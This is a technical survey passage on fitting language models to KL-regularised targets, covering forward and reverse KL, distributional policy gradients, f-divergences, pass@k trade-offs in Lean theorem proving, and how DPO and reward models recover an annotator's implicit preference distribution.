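The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n but much faster than log n, so the running time is greater than any polynomial. Therefore, neither P ≠ NP nor NP ⊄ P/poly has been proved or refuted. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026), Fortnow ranks P versus NP as the biggest open problem in mathematics and advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

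After the refutation, the exponential time hypothesis can no longer support a stronger version of the theorem in which the required computation grows exponentially, but Lin and colleagues claimed only faster-than-polynomial growth. The algorithm also does not make SAT easier in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

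### Pass rates under a yes-or-no reward

Filtered models are also the natural targets when the reward is a yes-or-no test, as it often is for mathematics and programming. The reward r is 1 for a response that passes and 0 for one that fails. Without a KL penalty, all policies that always pass have the same expected reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) analyses the effect of adding the penalty.

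Let A1 be the probability that the reference model passes. In the target, each passing response has its reference probability multiplied by e^(1/β), and failing responses keep theirs, so Z = 1 − A1 + A1 e^(1/β). The target's pass rate is

μ = A1 e^(1/β) / (1 − A1 + A1 e^(1/β))

Dividing μ by 1 − μ gives a simpler statement: the penalised objective multiplies the odds of passing by e^(1/β). Solving for β gives

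1/β = log[μ/(1 − μ)] − log[A1/(1 − A1)]

The divergence of the target from the reference model depends only on the two pass rates, because relative probabilities don't change among passing responses or among failing ones:

KL(p || π0) = μ log(μ/A1) + (1 − μ) log[(1 − μ)/(1 − A1)]

No policy with pass rate μ has a smaller divergence, since changing the proportions within either group increases it. As β falls from infinity to zero, μ rises from A1 to 1 and the divergence rises from zero towards −log A1. The table shows what a 90% pass rate requires.

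| Reference pass rate A1 | β for a 90% pass rate | KL at 90% | Upper limit, −log A1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.147 | 3.82 | 4.61 |
| 0.1 | 0.228 | 1.76 | 2.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.455 | 0.37 | 0.69 |

The same β produces different pass rates with different reference models, so Dymetman recommends choosing a pass rate instead. A developer would estimate A1 from a batch of the reference model's responses and use it to calculate β. But A1 varies between prompts, so a single β still produces a different pass rate for each.

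These equations also show when the SAT result matters for fine-tuning. Suppose a Boolean formula with n variables has exactly one solution and the reference model guesses assignments at random, so that A1 = 2⁻ⁿ. The target gives the solution probability one half when β is about 1/(n log 2). If β is much larger, the target is almost the same as the reference model and easy to approximate. At β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues call common, the target gives the solution a probability of at least one half for formulas with up to about 1,440 variables, and a policy that matched the target would have to solve them at least half of the time.

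### Approaching the filtered model from one side

As β approaches zero, the target approaches the filtered model, which we can write as f(y) = π0(y)/A1 for passing responses and 0 for the rest. On every passing response, f(y)/p(y) = 1/μ, so

KL(f || p) = −log μ

This goes to zero as μ goes to 1. The total variation distance between the target and the filtered model is 1 − μ, so it is 0.1 at a 90% pass rate.

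KL(p || f) is infinite because it averages log(p(y)/f(y)) over samples from p, and f(y) is zero for the samples that fail the test. KL(π || f) is also infinite for any policy π that fails with positive probability, as every softmax network does. A developer therefore can't replace p by f in the usual objective, because all trainable policies would score equally badly. The forward divergence KL(f || π) stays finite, and some training methods minimise it instead.

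If a policy can represent f, Dymetman shows that J prefers f to any given competitor once β is small enough. Among policies that only come close to f, J may prefer the wrong one. For two policies with pass rates μ₁ and μ₂,

J(π₂) − J(π₁) = (μ₂ − μ₁) − β [KL(π₂ || π0) − KL(π₁ || π0)]

When β is small enough, J is higher for whichever policy passes more often. Dymetman gives an example with five responses, of which the first three pass. The reference model gives them probabilities (0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25, 0.25), so the filtered model is (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0). One policy keeps the filtered model's proportions but fails 7% of the time. Another, (0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01), fails only 2% of the time but nearly always gives the third response. Their total variation distances from the filtered model are 0.07 and 0.54, yet J is higher for the second policy when β is below about 0.064.

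Everything up to this point is proved. Dymetman then argues that misspecified language models will collapse when β is small. A next-token model can easily memorise one passing response, but to reproduce f it needs the right probabilities at every branching point. The reachable policies with the highest pass rates therefore tend to concentrate on a few responses, and a small β pushes training towards them. Dymetman calls this prediction qualitative, and how well it describes a network with billions of parameters depends on how closely that network can approximate f.

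### The bigram experiment

Dymetman illustrates the prediction with a model small enough for exact calculation. The vocabulary is 0, 1 and 2, and every response is three tokens long, so there are 27 possible sequences. A sequence passes if its first and last tokens match, which is true of nine of them. The reference model is a trigram model, so the last token can depend on both earlier ones. Its logits are random, and about 35% of its responses pass.

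The policy is a bigram model, in which each token depends only on the one before it. It chooses the last token without access to the first, so it cannot represent f. Dymetman trained the policy by gradient ascent on J for 8,000 steps, starting from the reference model and summing over all 27 sequences instead of sampling.

| 1/β | Entropy | Policy reached |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.52 | 37% (0,0,0), with about 19 sequences in use |
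| 5 | 1.10 | 63% (0,0,0), 20% (1,1,1), 14% (2,2,2) |
| 10 | 0.22 | 97% (0,0,0), 1.7% (0,2,0), 0.5% (0,1,0) |
| 20 | 0.06 | 99.3% (0,0,0) |
| 100 | 0.04 | 99.6% (0,0,0) |

As 1/β increased, the policy's entropy fell from about 3.1 near the reference model to 0.04, compared with about 2.0 for f. At 1/β = 5, the policy had learned to repeat the same token, a pattern that a bigram model can represent. At higher values of 1/β, it almost always produced one sequence. The total variation distance from f first fell, as probability moved from failing to passing sequences, and then rose to about 0.67. The forward divergence KL(f || π) rose throughout, to about 6.3.

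Dymetman also searched the bigram family for the policies closest to f. The best one in total variation is at a distance of about 0.37, much closer than the policy that training reached. The best one in forward KL has a divergence of about 1.02. The pattern was the same with eight random reference models. At 1/β = 50, the trained policies passed 99.6% of the time on average, but their mean distance from f was 0.70, compared with 0.36 for the best policies in the family.

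However, the policy that minimises forward KL passes only 39% of the time, barely more than the reference model. Since f never fails, the policy's total variation distance from f is at least 0.61, not much less than the collapsed policy's. When the model is too simple for the task, forward KL preserves the variety but loses most of the accuracy, while reverse KL with a small β does the opposite, so someone who wants one correct answer would choose the collapsed policy.

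The experiment is also weaker evidence about misspecification than it appears, because a bigram model can score higher under J than it does by producing a single sequence. A bigram policy passes every time only if the middle token determines both the first token and the last. Such a policy can still produce three sequences, one for each middle token, such as the three repeated-token sequences. A policy that always passes and keeps the reference model's proportions on a set of sequences has a KL divergence of −log π0(set) from the reference model, so adding sequences to the set lowers the divergence. By Dymetman's figures, f gives (0,0,0) a probability of about 0.33 and the three repeated-token sequences about 0.51 together. At β = 0.01, keeping all three instead of only (0,0,0) would raise J by 0.01 · log(0.51/0.33), or about 0.004.

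Gradient ascent missed this small improvement. Misspecification can explain why the policy dropped six of the nine passing sequences, but that loss alone would leave the policy at a distance of at most 0.49 from f. The further collapse from three sequences to one, and the rise in distance to 0.67, are failures of optimisation.

### When the target is within reach but training misses it

Dymetman found the same kind of failure without misspecification. With a trigram policy, the family contains f and every target p, yet gradient ascent from the reference model still collapsed when 1/β was large. Dymetman calls this the *optimisation gap*. Early in training, the pass rate dominates the gradient, and the policy concentrates on a few passing sequences before the penalty has much effect. Recovery is slow because, with softmax probabilities, the gradient that would restore a sequence shrinks with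 the sequence's probability.

Starting from the solution for a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse. This suggests lowering β in stages, though results on three-token sequences are weak evidence about language models. The result also means that a loss of variety in a large model doesn't show that the model can't represent the target. GX-Chen and colleagues' integer task is an example, since any language model can give two numbers equal probability.

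### When the gradient belongs to another objective

The bigram experiment used the exact gradient of J. Most of the common ways of including the penalty in language-model training don't give that gradient, even on average. Shah and colleagues derive the gradients these methods give instead.

Developers use two estimates of the KL divergence at each token. K1 is log(π/π0). K3 is π0/π − 1 − log(π0/π), which is never negative and usually varies less. Both equal KL(π || π0) on average. Developers can subtract either estimate from the reward or add it to the loss. In the table, R is the gradient of KL(π || π0), and F is the gradient of KL(π0 || π) at each token, averaged over texts from the policy.

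| Estimate | Penalty gradient when used in the reward | Penalty gradient when used in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | R | 0 |
| K3 | R − F | F |

Adding K1 to the loss does not change the expected gradient, because Σ π ∇log π = ∇ Σ π = 0. It adds only noise, which may be why some of these runs were unstable. The stable runs performed much like runs without a penalty.

Putting K3 in the reward gives the gradient R − F, where R is the gradient of KL(π || π0) and F is the gradient of KL(π0 || π). Training therefore lowers the first divergence but raises the second, which can grow without limit as the policy drops tokens that the reference model uses. This is a plausible reason why these runs collapsed, as they did at all four penalty strengths from 0.05 to 1. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse more generally to high bias and variance. Using K3 in both the reward and the loss gives R,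 the correct gradient, and models trained that way did better than those with K3 only in the loss, as in GRPO.

The gain from using K1 in the reward instead of K3 in the loss varied by model. With β = 0.05, the relative gains for Qwen2.5-7B were 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, they were 16% on mathematics and 4% on science.

These scores measure accuracy, and a policy can become more accurate without getting closer to p. Increasing β consistently lowered the scores, and the best model on a code-reasoning task was trained without a KL penalty. The penalty was more useful when the responses came from older copies of the policy, as they do in large training runs that generate text and update the model in parallel. None of the four versions has the correct gradient in that setting, but K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss each stabilised training that was otherwise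 unstable.

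## How can a model be fitted to a target that cannot be sampled directly?

Training on J needs only responses that the policy generates. The reverse KL, KL(π || p), is an average over those responses, and the unknown constant Z adds the same log Z to every term, so it does not affect the gradient. The forward KL, KL(p || π), is an average over responses from the target p, which we usually cannot generate quickly. However, we can compute the unnormalised weight of any response y we already have, P(y) = π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β), which equals Z · p(y).

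Rejection sampling gives exact samples from some targets. One such target is a filtered model, which is the reference model conditioned on its response passing a test. To sample from it, one generates responses from the reference model and keeps those that pass. If a fraction A1 passes, each kept response takes 1/A1 attempts on average. In the experiments in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023), GPT-2 used the word "Wikileaks" in about 8 of every million texts, so getting one text that contains it would take about 125,000 attempts on average.

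### The distributional policy gradient

Importance weighting lets us compute an average over p from samples of the policy, by multiplying each sample's contribution by p(y)/π(y). It requires the policy to give some probability to every response that the target can produce. Applied to the gradient of the forward KL, it gives

∇KL(p || π) = −Σ p(y) ∇log π(y)

= −Σ π(y) [p(y)/π(y)] ∇log π(y)

= −(1/Z) Σ π(y) [P(y)/π(y)] ∇log π(y)

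The first line holds because the entropy of p doesn't depend on the policy. To follow this gradient, one samples responses from the policy and raises the log-probability of each response y in proportion to P(y)/π(y). Parshakova and colleagues introduced this method, the *distributional policy gradient* (DPG), in 2019.

Khalifa and colleagues used it in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020) for a method called generation with distributional control. The developer specifies averages over the model's whole output, for example that every text is about science and half of them mention a woman. Among the distributions with these averages, the target is the one closest to the reference model in KL(p || π0). It has the form

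p(y) ∝ π0(y) · exp(Σ λᵢ φᵢ(y))

where φᵢ(y) is 1 if the text has property i and 0 otherwise, and the coefficients λᵢ are tuned until the averages are right. A property that every text must have acts as a filter. DPG then fits the policy to this target. No score for a single text can express the demand that half of all texts mention a woman. Once the coefficients are known, though, the target is the same as for a reward of Σ λᵢ φᵢ(y) with β = 1.

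Z scales the whole gradient, so for a single prompt we can absorb it into the learning rate. We can estimate Z by averaging P(y)/π(y) over the policy's responses, since Σ π(y) · P(y)/π(y) = Σ P(y) = Z. Z stays fixed while the policy changes, so we can pool estimates from all stages of training. Subtracting a constant from every weight doesn't change the expected gradient, because Σ π ∇log π = 0. Subtracting Z from each weight and then dividing by Z gives p(y)/π(y) − 1, which is positive for responses the policy produces too rarely and negative for those it produces too often. In the toy case with β = 1, when the policy still equals the reference model, the weights of A, B and C are −0.64, −0.03 and 1.65.

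These weights can be very noisy. Their variance is Σ p(y)²/π(y) − 1, which for a filtered model at the start of training equals 1/A1 − 1. If one text in a thousand passes, the ratio p(y)/π(y) is 1,000 for that text and 0 for the others. Long responses make the weights noisier, because the ratio is a product with one factor per token. If the target gives each token 1.01 times the probability that the policy does, the ratio after 500 tokens is about 145.

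Noise also weakens the main advantage of forward KL, its heavy penalty for omitting responses. In the earlier two-response example, the policy gives one response a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.5. Its ratio is 500, but 90% of batches of 100 responses don't contain it, so training on those batches does nothing to restore its probability.

*On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues, 2022) compared DPG with reward maximisation. The two update rules look alike, except that DPG has the ratio P(y)/π(y) in place of the reward. But DPG doesn't maximise the average of this ratio, which is Z for every policy. It treats the ratio as fixed during each update, although the ratio depends on the policy. Korbak and colleagues argued that techniques for reducing noise in reinforcement learning should still work at each step, and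 they adopted the most common one, subtracting a baseline. The natural baseline for DPG is Z.

They tested the baseline on ten tasks, including making GPT-style models use a given word, keep to a topic, express positive or negative sentiment, or mention women in half of their texts. With the baseline, models satisfied the constraints better, and training was more stable with small batches and needed fewer samples. Subtracting a baseline is now routine, so the comparison is mainly of historical interest.

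### Reward-weighted fine-tuning

One can also take the samples from the reference model. The ratio p(y)/π0(y) is exp(r(y)/β)/Z, so

KL(p || π) = constant − (1/Z) · (average of exp(r(y)/β) · log π(y) over responses y drawn from π0)

A developer can therefore generate responses once, weight each by exp(r(y)/β), and train with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, a method called *reward-weighted fine-tuning*. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) proves for a single prompt that the method's optimum is the forward-KL projection of p, meaning the policy in the model family with the lowest KL(p || π). In experiments on Qwen3 models with equal budgets, reward-weighted fine-tuning performed about as well as standard methods.

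With a yes-or-no test and β close to zero, only passing responses have noticeable weight. The method then becomes *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*, in which the developer discards failed responses and trains the model to imitate the rest. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) derives it as a special case of DPG and points out two disadvantages. The reference model may fail most of the time, which wastes samples, whereas DPG samples from a policy that passes more often as training goes on. The policy can also overfit to a fixed set of responses.

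A small β also makes the result depend on a few samples. In the toy case with β = 0.1, C has 22,000 times the weight of B. If a developer draws ten responses from the reference model, there is an 11% chance that none is C, and training would then almost always produce a policy that answers B.

### How dropping Z reweights the prompts

For a single prompt the factor 1/Z is harmless, but Z differs between prompts. Practical versions of the loss, including Fan's, add up exp(r/β) · log π over all prompts without dividing by Z(x). Since π0 · exp(r/β) = Z(x) · p, they minimise

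Σₓ Z(x) · KL(p(· | x) || π(· | x))

so a prompt counts in proportion to its Z. With yes-or-no rewards and a small β, Z(x) is roughly A1 · e^(1/β). A prompt that the reference model solves 90% of the time then counts nine times as much as one that it solves 10% of the time. At β = 1 the factor is only 2.2. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning has the same effect in a more visible form: from 100 attempts at each prompt, the developer keeps 90 examples of the easy one and 10 of the hard one.

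If the model can represent the targets for all prompts, the prompt weights don't change the optimum, because the same policy brings every divergence to zero. They matter when the model is misspecified and can fit some prompts better only by fitting others worse. For example, the target might be 80% terse answers and 20% detailed ones on an easy prompt, and the reverse on a hard one. A model that can't distinguish the prompts must use the same mixture for both. The best mixture is 50% terse with equal weights, and 74% terse with weights of 9 to 1 in favour of the easy prompt. Even a flexible model may fit the heavily weighted prompts first, so the weights also matter if training stops early.

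A learned reward creates a further problem, because comparisons fix the rewards for each prompt only up to a constant. At β = 0.1, adding 1 to all of a prompt's rewards multiplies its weight by 22,000 but leaves its target unchanged. J doesn't have this problem, because the constant only shifts its value. In reward-weighted fine-tuning, one can remove the constant by dividing each weight by the average weight of the responses to the same prompt, which estimates Z(x). The estimate is poor when there are few responses. If the reward is a yes-or-no test and every response fails, the prompt contributes almost nothing useful with or without the division.

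GRPO reweights prompts by dividing each reward's deviation from the group average by the group's standard deviation. According to Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, with yes-or-no rewards this amounts to maximising 2 arcsin √μ for each prompt, where μ is the policy's current pass rate. An improvement in the pass rate then has weight 1/√(μ(1 − μ)). This weight is 3.3 at a pass rate of either 10% or 90%, and 2 at 50%, so GRPO favours very hard and very easy prompts equally.

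### A family of divergences

Forward and reverse KL are two members of a large family. An *f-divergence* is defined by a convex function f with f(1) = 0:

D(π || p) = Σ p(y) · f(π(y)/p(y))

The choice f(t) = −log t gives the forward KL, and f(t) = t log t gives the reverse KL. Go and colleagues prove that one gradient formula covers the whole family. When we differentiate each term, the factor p(y) cancels:

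∇D(π || p) = Σ f′(π(y)/p(y)) ∇π(y) = Σ π(y) f′(π(y)/p(y)) ∇log π(y)

Any f-divergence can be minimised with samples from the policy by giving each response the weight −f′(π(y)/p(y)), which depends only on the ratio ρ = p(y)/π(y). The table omits constants that don't affect the expected gradient. Its last row is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the policy and the target are from an equal mixture of the two.

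| Divergence | Weight of a sampled response | At ρ = 0.001 | At ρ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | ρ − 1 | −1.0 | 999 |
| Reverse KL | log ρ | −6.9 | 6.9 |
| Total variation | 0.5 if ρ > 1, −0.5 if ρ < 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon | log((1 + ρ)/2) | −0.7 | 6.2 |

When the target is a filtered model, every failing response has ρ = 0. The reverse-KL weight is negative infinity for these responses, while the other three weights are finite. Reverse KL is also the only one of the four that doesn't require Z.

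Go and colleagues compared the four divergences on a range of tasks, mostly with the smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters). One task used a sentiment classifier's log-probability as the reward, with β = 0.1. Minimising reverse KL produced the lowest reverse KL and the most positive texts, but the texts were less varied and the other three divergences did not fall. Minimising any of the other three reduced all four.

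On other tasks, forward KL did worst. When the model had to include a given word, training on forward KL ended with a higher forward KL than training on the other divergences did. Reverse KL did best on a task that required biographies about science, half of them with more female than male pronouns, although it again lowered the entropy. Total variation did poorly when the reference model was already close to the target, because its weight jumps from −0.5 to 0.5 at ρ = 1. Jensen–Shannon best balanced satisfying the preference with keeping variety. On the sentiment task, the four divergences ranked much the same in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

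Go and colleagues blame the noisy weights for the failures of forward KL. In one check that supports this, they chose a target that the policy could represent exactly, so that every divergence had the same optimum. Training with forward KL still lagged well behind the others. The policy trained with reverse KL lost a lot of entropy at first and then recovered. Larger batches made the forward-KL weights less noisy but didn't close the gap. A developer who wants a low forward KL may therefore do better by minimising a different divergence.

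### Accuracy with one attempt and with many

Mathematical proofs are a good test of variety, because a computer can check them and a user can try many times. The usual measure is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. For example, suppose training raises the success rate on one problem from 50% to 100% and lowers it on another from 2% to zero. Average pass@1 then rises from 26% to 50%, while average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

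Kruszewski and colleagues measured both while training models towards the filtered model f, with divergences between forward and reverse KL. The *α-divergence* gives a sampled response the weight

(ρ^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α)

The weight equals the forward-KL weight, ρ − 1, at α = 0 and approaches log ρ as α approaches 1. A response with ρ = 1,000 has a weight of 61 at α = 0.5, compared with 999 under forward KL.

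They also prove a formula that separates accuracy from variety. Let μ be the policy's pass rate and π₁ the policy conditioned on passing. For α between 0 and 1,

D(π, f) = (1 − μ^α)/(α(1 − α)) + μ^α · D(π₁, f)

The first term penalises failures, and the second penalises wrong proportions among the passing responses. As α approaches 0, the sum becomes −log μ + KL(f || π₁), so both terms matter. As α approaches 1, the first term grows without limit while the second stays finite, so training mainly maximises the pass rate. In the paper's small example, f gives two responses probability 0.5 each and a failing response zero. Under forward KL, an almost uniform policy is closer to f than one that gives 80% to a single correct response and fails 10% of the time (0.42 against 0.57). At α = 0.5, the second policy is closer (0.58 against 0.75).

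The main experiment used DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a model with 7 billion parameters that writes proofs in the formal language Lean. The model was trained on about 10,000 problems for 200 steps, with 512 proofs per step, and tested on 200 other problems with 256 attempts at each.

| Method | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.3 | 86.5 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0 | 81.0 |
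| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7 | 87.0 |
| ReMax, another reward maximiser | 69.5 | 84.5 |
| α = 0 | 61.8 | 88.0 |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 |
| α = 0.96 | 69.6 | 86.0 |
| α = 0.997 | 72.2 | 83.5 |

GRPO without a penalty raised pass@1 by almost 15 points, but with 256 attempts the trained model solved 11 fewer problems than the untrained model. The untrained model overtook it at about 16 attempts. On one problem, all 16 proofs sampled from the trained model were identical. Training with α = 0.25 solved the most problems in 256 attempts, while α = 0.997, close to the reverse-KL end, was the most accurate with a single attempt. The divergence that preserves the least variety is therefore the best choice here if a user can make only one attempt.

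The gains in pass@256 are small. Each problem is worth half a point, so the model trained with α = 0.25 solved only four more problems than the untrained model and three more than GRPO with β = 0.1. Intermediate values of α look more useful. With α = 0.96, the model nearly matched GRPO's pass@1 and solved only one fewer problem than the untrained model at pass@256.

It is also hard to attribute the differences to the direction of the KL divergence. GRPO without a penalty has no target of the form p. With a penalty of β = 0.1, samples from the target would pass more than 99% of the time on any problem that the reference model solves at least 1% of the time. The trained model passed only 60.7% of the time on average. The short run may explain part of this gap, and GRPO's penalty, which doesn't have J's gradient, may explain more.

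Training with α = 0 also only approximates forward KL minimisation in this experiment. Kruszewski and colleagues capped the weights at 10 because training was otherwise unstable at small α. They also estimated Z for each problem from the same four proofs they trained on. Each proof's own ratio is included in that average, so no estimated ratio can exceed 4. For a problem that the reference model solves 1% of the time, the true ratio for a correct proof is 100 at the start of training. Estimating Z in advance from 128 proofs gave no clear improvement. The model trained with α = 0 is still far from the filtered model, which would pass every time. As in Dymetman's bigram experiment, fitting f by forward KL preserved variety but sacrificed some accuracy, though here incomplete training could produce the same pattern.

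### Matching rewards without forward KL

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, also present their method as matching a distribution instead of maximising reward, but it minimises the reverse KL. A small network learns an estimate of log Z for each prompt, and training minimises the square of

log Z + log π(y) − log π0(y) − r(y)/β

This expression is zero for every response when π = p and Z is correct. When responses are sampled from the current policy, the expected gradient of the square with respect to the policy is twice the gradient of KL(π || p), and the learned log Z acts only as a baseline. FlowRL therefore has the same objective as J in principle, but Zhu and colleagues divide the two log-probabilities by the length of the response, because gradients otherwise explode on responses of up to 8,000 tokens. This changes the target, since the same reward now changes the probability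 of a long response much more than that of a short one.

The FlowRL experiments trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks, averaging accuracy over 16 attempts at each problem. This measures single-attempt accuracy, not the chance that one of the 16 succeeds. On average, FlowRL improved on GRPO by 10.0% and on PPO by 5.1%. It also produced more varied solutions, so a method based on reverse KL can yield more variety than ordinary reward maximisation.

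*Beyond Mode Collapse* did not find the same accuracy gain for FlowRL over GRPO. It trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with both methods and also tested on six mathematics benchmarks, where FlowRL averaged 40.2% and GRPO 42.5%. The paper's own method, DMPO, averaged 44.5%. DMPO adds a term to the GRPO loss that compares two distributions over each group of eight responses, one based on their rewards and the other on their average log-probability per token. The paper describes this term as an approximation to forward KL, but it is a squared difference, chosen for stability. The term also shares DPG's weakness with neglected responses, since it can't restore a kind of solution that the policy has stopped producing and that therefore appears in none of the groups.

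The main tests presented optimisation problems, such as finding a short route through a set of cities, as images. The score compares each solution with that of a conventional algorithm and counts invalid answers as zero. With one attempt, DMPO scored 43.1%, GRPO 38.4% and FlowRL 38.9%. In a separate test with up to 16 attempts, both DMPO and GRPO found a valid solution to almost every problem (97.9% and 96.0%), but DMPO's solutions were better, scoring 58.3% against 51.9%. DMPO scored only 25.9% with one attempt in that test, well below its 43.1% in the main tests, so figures from the two shouldn't be combined.

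Training on the matching term alone, without the GRPO loss, lowered the score to 38.5%, practically the same as GRPO's. The improvement came from combining the two terms, so it is not evidence that matching a distribution works better than maximising reward.

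## What do pairwise comparisons reveal about an annotator?

The methods so far take the reward as given and differ in how they fit the policy to the resulting target. In preference fine-tuning, the reward is itself estimated from people's choices between two responses. Dumoulin and colleagues treat this step as density estimation, where the unknown distribution is the annotator's.

### The annotator's implicit distribution

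They assume that an annotator has an *implicit preference distribution* p* over the responses to a prompt, and prefers a to b with probability

P(a beats b) = p*(a) / [p*(a) + p*(b)]

This is the *Luce choice rule*, obtained from the Bradley–Terry formula by dividing each weight exp(r) by the sum of all the weights. The sum cancels, so the choice probabilities stay the same. In the toy case the weights are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, so p* = (0.090, 0.245, 0.665).

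Psychologists have used this rule to draw samples from people's implicit distributions. In a procedure Sanborn and Griffiths described in 2007, a person repeatedly chooses between the current item and a new one, and the winner becomes the current item. Suppose the person follows Luce's rule, and for any two items a and b, b is as likely to be proposed when a is current as a is when b is current. Then, in the long run, each item is current for a fraction of the time equal to its probability under p*. At those fractions, switches from a to b occur at a rate proportional to p*(a) p*(b)/[p*(a) + p*(b)], and switches from b to a occur at the same rate, so they balance. With the toy annotator, C would be the current item 66.5% of the time.

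Dumoulin and colleagues' first theorem is that reward modelling estimates p*. If annotators follow Luce's rule and every pair of responses has a positive chance of appearing in the data, the expected comparison loss is lowest when r(y) = log p*(y) + c for some constant c.

For any one pair, the expected loss is the cross-entropy between the annotator's choice probabilities and the model's, so minimising it minimises the KL divergence between them. The choice r = log p* brings this divergence to zero for every pair, so any other minimiser must do the same. The odds then agree:

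p*(a)/p*(b) = exp(r(a) − r(b))

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

log p*(a) − r(a) = log p*(b) − r(b)

The left side depends only on a and the right side only on b, yet they are equal for every pair, so both must equal a constant. Dividing exp(r) by its sum removes the constant and gives p*.

Dumoulin and colleagues tested this on numbers between −10 and 10. The annotator's distribution had a narrow peak at −2.5 with 40% of the probability and a broader one at 2.5 with 60%. They drew 32,768 pairs uniformly, simulated the annotator's choice for each, and trained a small network on the results. Its normalised output closely matched both peaks. This is an easy case because that many pairs densely cover a one-dimensional interval.

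Dumoulin and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that p* would be a good policy. An annotator who picks C over A 88% of the time may still want a model that never answers A.

### What the comparisons leave open

The constant c can differ between prompts, because annotators compare only responses to the same prompt. The comparisons therefore don't reveal whether the best answer to one prompt is better than the worst answer to another.

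Annotators don't have to compare every pair of responses to a prompt, as long as a chain of comparisons connects them. If the log-odds are 1 for B over A and 1 for C over B, they add up to 2 for C over A, which gives the correct probability of 0.881. But if no chain connects two groups of responses, each group has its own constant, and the data contain no information about how the groups rank against each other.

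Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove a version of the theorem for this case. If some available reward reproduces the annotators' choice probabilities, the fitted reward reproduces them on the pairs that occur in the data. They also show that the comparison loss weights each pair by how often it occurs.

These weights matter when the reward model can't represent log p*. Suppose it must give A and B the same reward. If annotators see the pair A–C ten times as often as B–C, the best fit gives C a probability of 0.77. If they see B–C ten times as often as A–C, it gives C 0.59. Minimising KL(p* || q) over the same family would give 0.665 in both cases. Fitting comparisons is therefore equivalent to minimising a forward KL to p* only in that a sufficiently flexible model reaches the same optimum.

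With language, annotators see a tiny fraction of the possible responses, and the network has to generalise to the rest. Dumoulin and colleagues also used 2¹⁵ pairs in an experiment with a small language model. Its vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and maximum length of 50 tokens allow about 10²²⁴ texts, yet the comparisons still steered the model reasonably well. The researchers suggest two explanations: natural text may occupy a small, regular part of this space, or steering a model may not require an accurate estimate of p*.

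Generalisation depends on which responses the annotators compared. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on prompts and responses from one of the four, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback predicted 82.2% of the test preferences, compared with 74.0% and 74.8% for models trained on two datasets that emphasise safety. (Another reward model supplied the test labels, so these figures measure agreement with that model.)

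Missing comparisons affect the policy directly in DPO, because the loss depends only on the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's. Suppose annotators compare A with C but never see B. At β = 1, the loss is lowest whenever C is 2.96 times as probable as A. With probabilities listed in the order A, B, C, the policies (0.177, 0.300, 0.523) and (0.025, 0.900, 0.075) both satisfy this condition. The second policy gives C, the response people prefer, less probability than the reference model did.

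Something similar happens in practice. *Differential Information Distribution* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) and *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) both report that the probability of the chosen responses falls during DPO training. Xiao and colleagues consider this harmful. In their tests, DPO lowered Mistral-7B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 28.1% to 21.8%.

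Won and colleagues argue that the fall can be useful, because following varied instructions requires spreading probability more widely. They built a variant of DPO that raises the probability of chosen responses. The variant did better than DPO on questions that test knowledge. On a benchmark of open-ended requests, however, it won 24.0% of comparisons on one dataset, while DPO won 25.4% to 30.0%, depending on β. Whether the fall is harmful therefore seems to depend on the task. The DPO loss doesn't determine this, because the lost probability goes to responses that nobody compared.

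### A family of choice rules

Annotators may not follow Luce's rule, so Dumoulin and colleagues extend the result to a family of rules:

P(a beats b) = σ(Ω(a) − Ω(b)), where Ω(y) = f(y) · log p*(y) + g(y) and f(y) > 0

The model predicts choices with the same formula, using its own distribution π in place of p*. The second theorem is that if the annotator and the model share f and g, the loss is lowest when π = p*.

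The first theorem's argument shows that at the optimum the two versions of Ω differ by a constant C. The g terms cancel, which leaves

p*(y) = π(y) · exp(C/f(y))

Both sides must sum to 1 over all responses. If C were positive, every factor exp(C/f(y)) would exceed 1 and the right side would sum to more than 1. If C were negative, the right side would sum to less than 1. So C = 0 and π = p*. We can determine the constant because a policy, unlike a reward, is normalised.

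| Choice rule | f(y) | g(y) |
|---|---|---|
| Luce | 1 | 0 |
| Length-normalised Luce | 1/(number of tokens) | 0 |
| DPO | β | −β log π0(y) |

With the plain Luce rule, the developer uses log π(y) as the reward and trains the policy on the comparisons without a reference model. This rule favours short texts simply because their probabilities are products of fewer factors, so the length-normalised rule compares average log-probabilities per token. The DPO rule compares how much more probable each response is under p* than under the reference model.

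### Which distribution does DPO recover?

If annotators judge responses relative to the reference model, with the same β as the developer uses, the second theorem applies and DPO recovers p*. If they follow Luce's rule instead, the optimum satisfies

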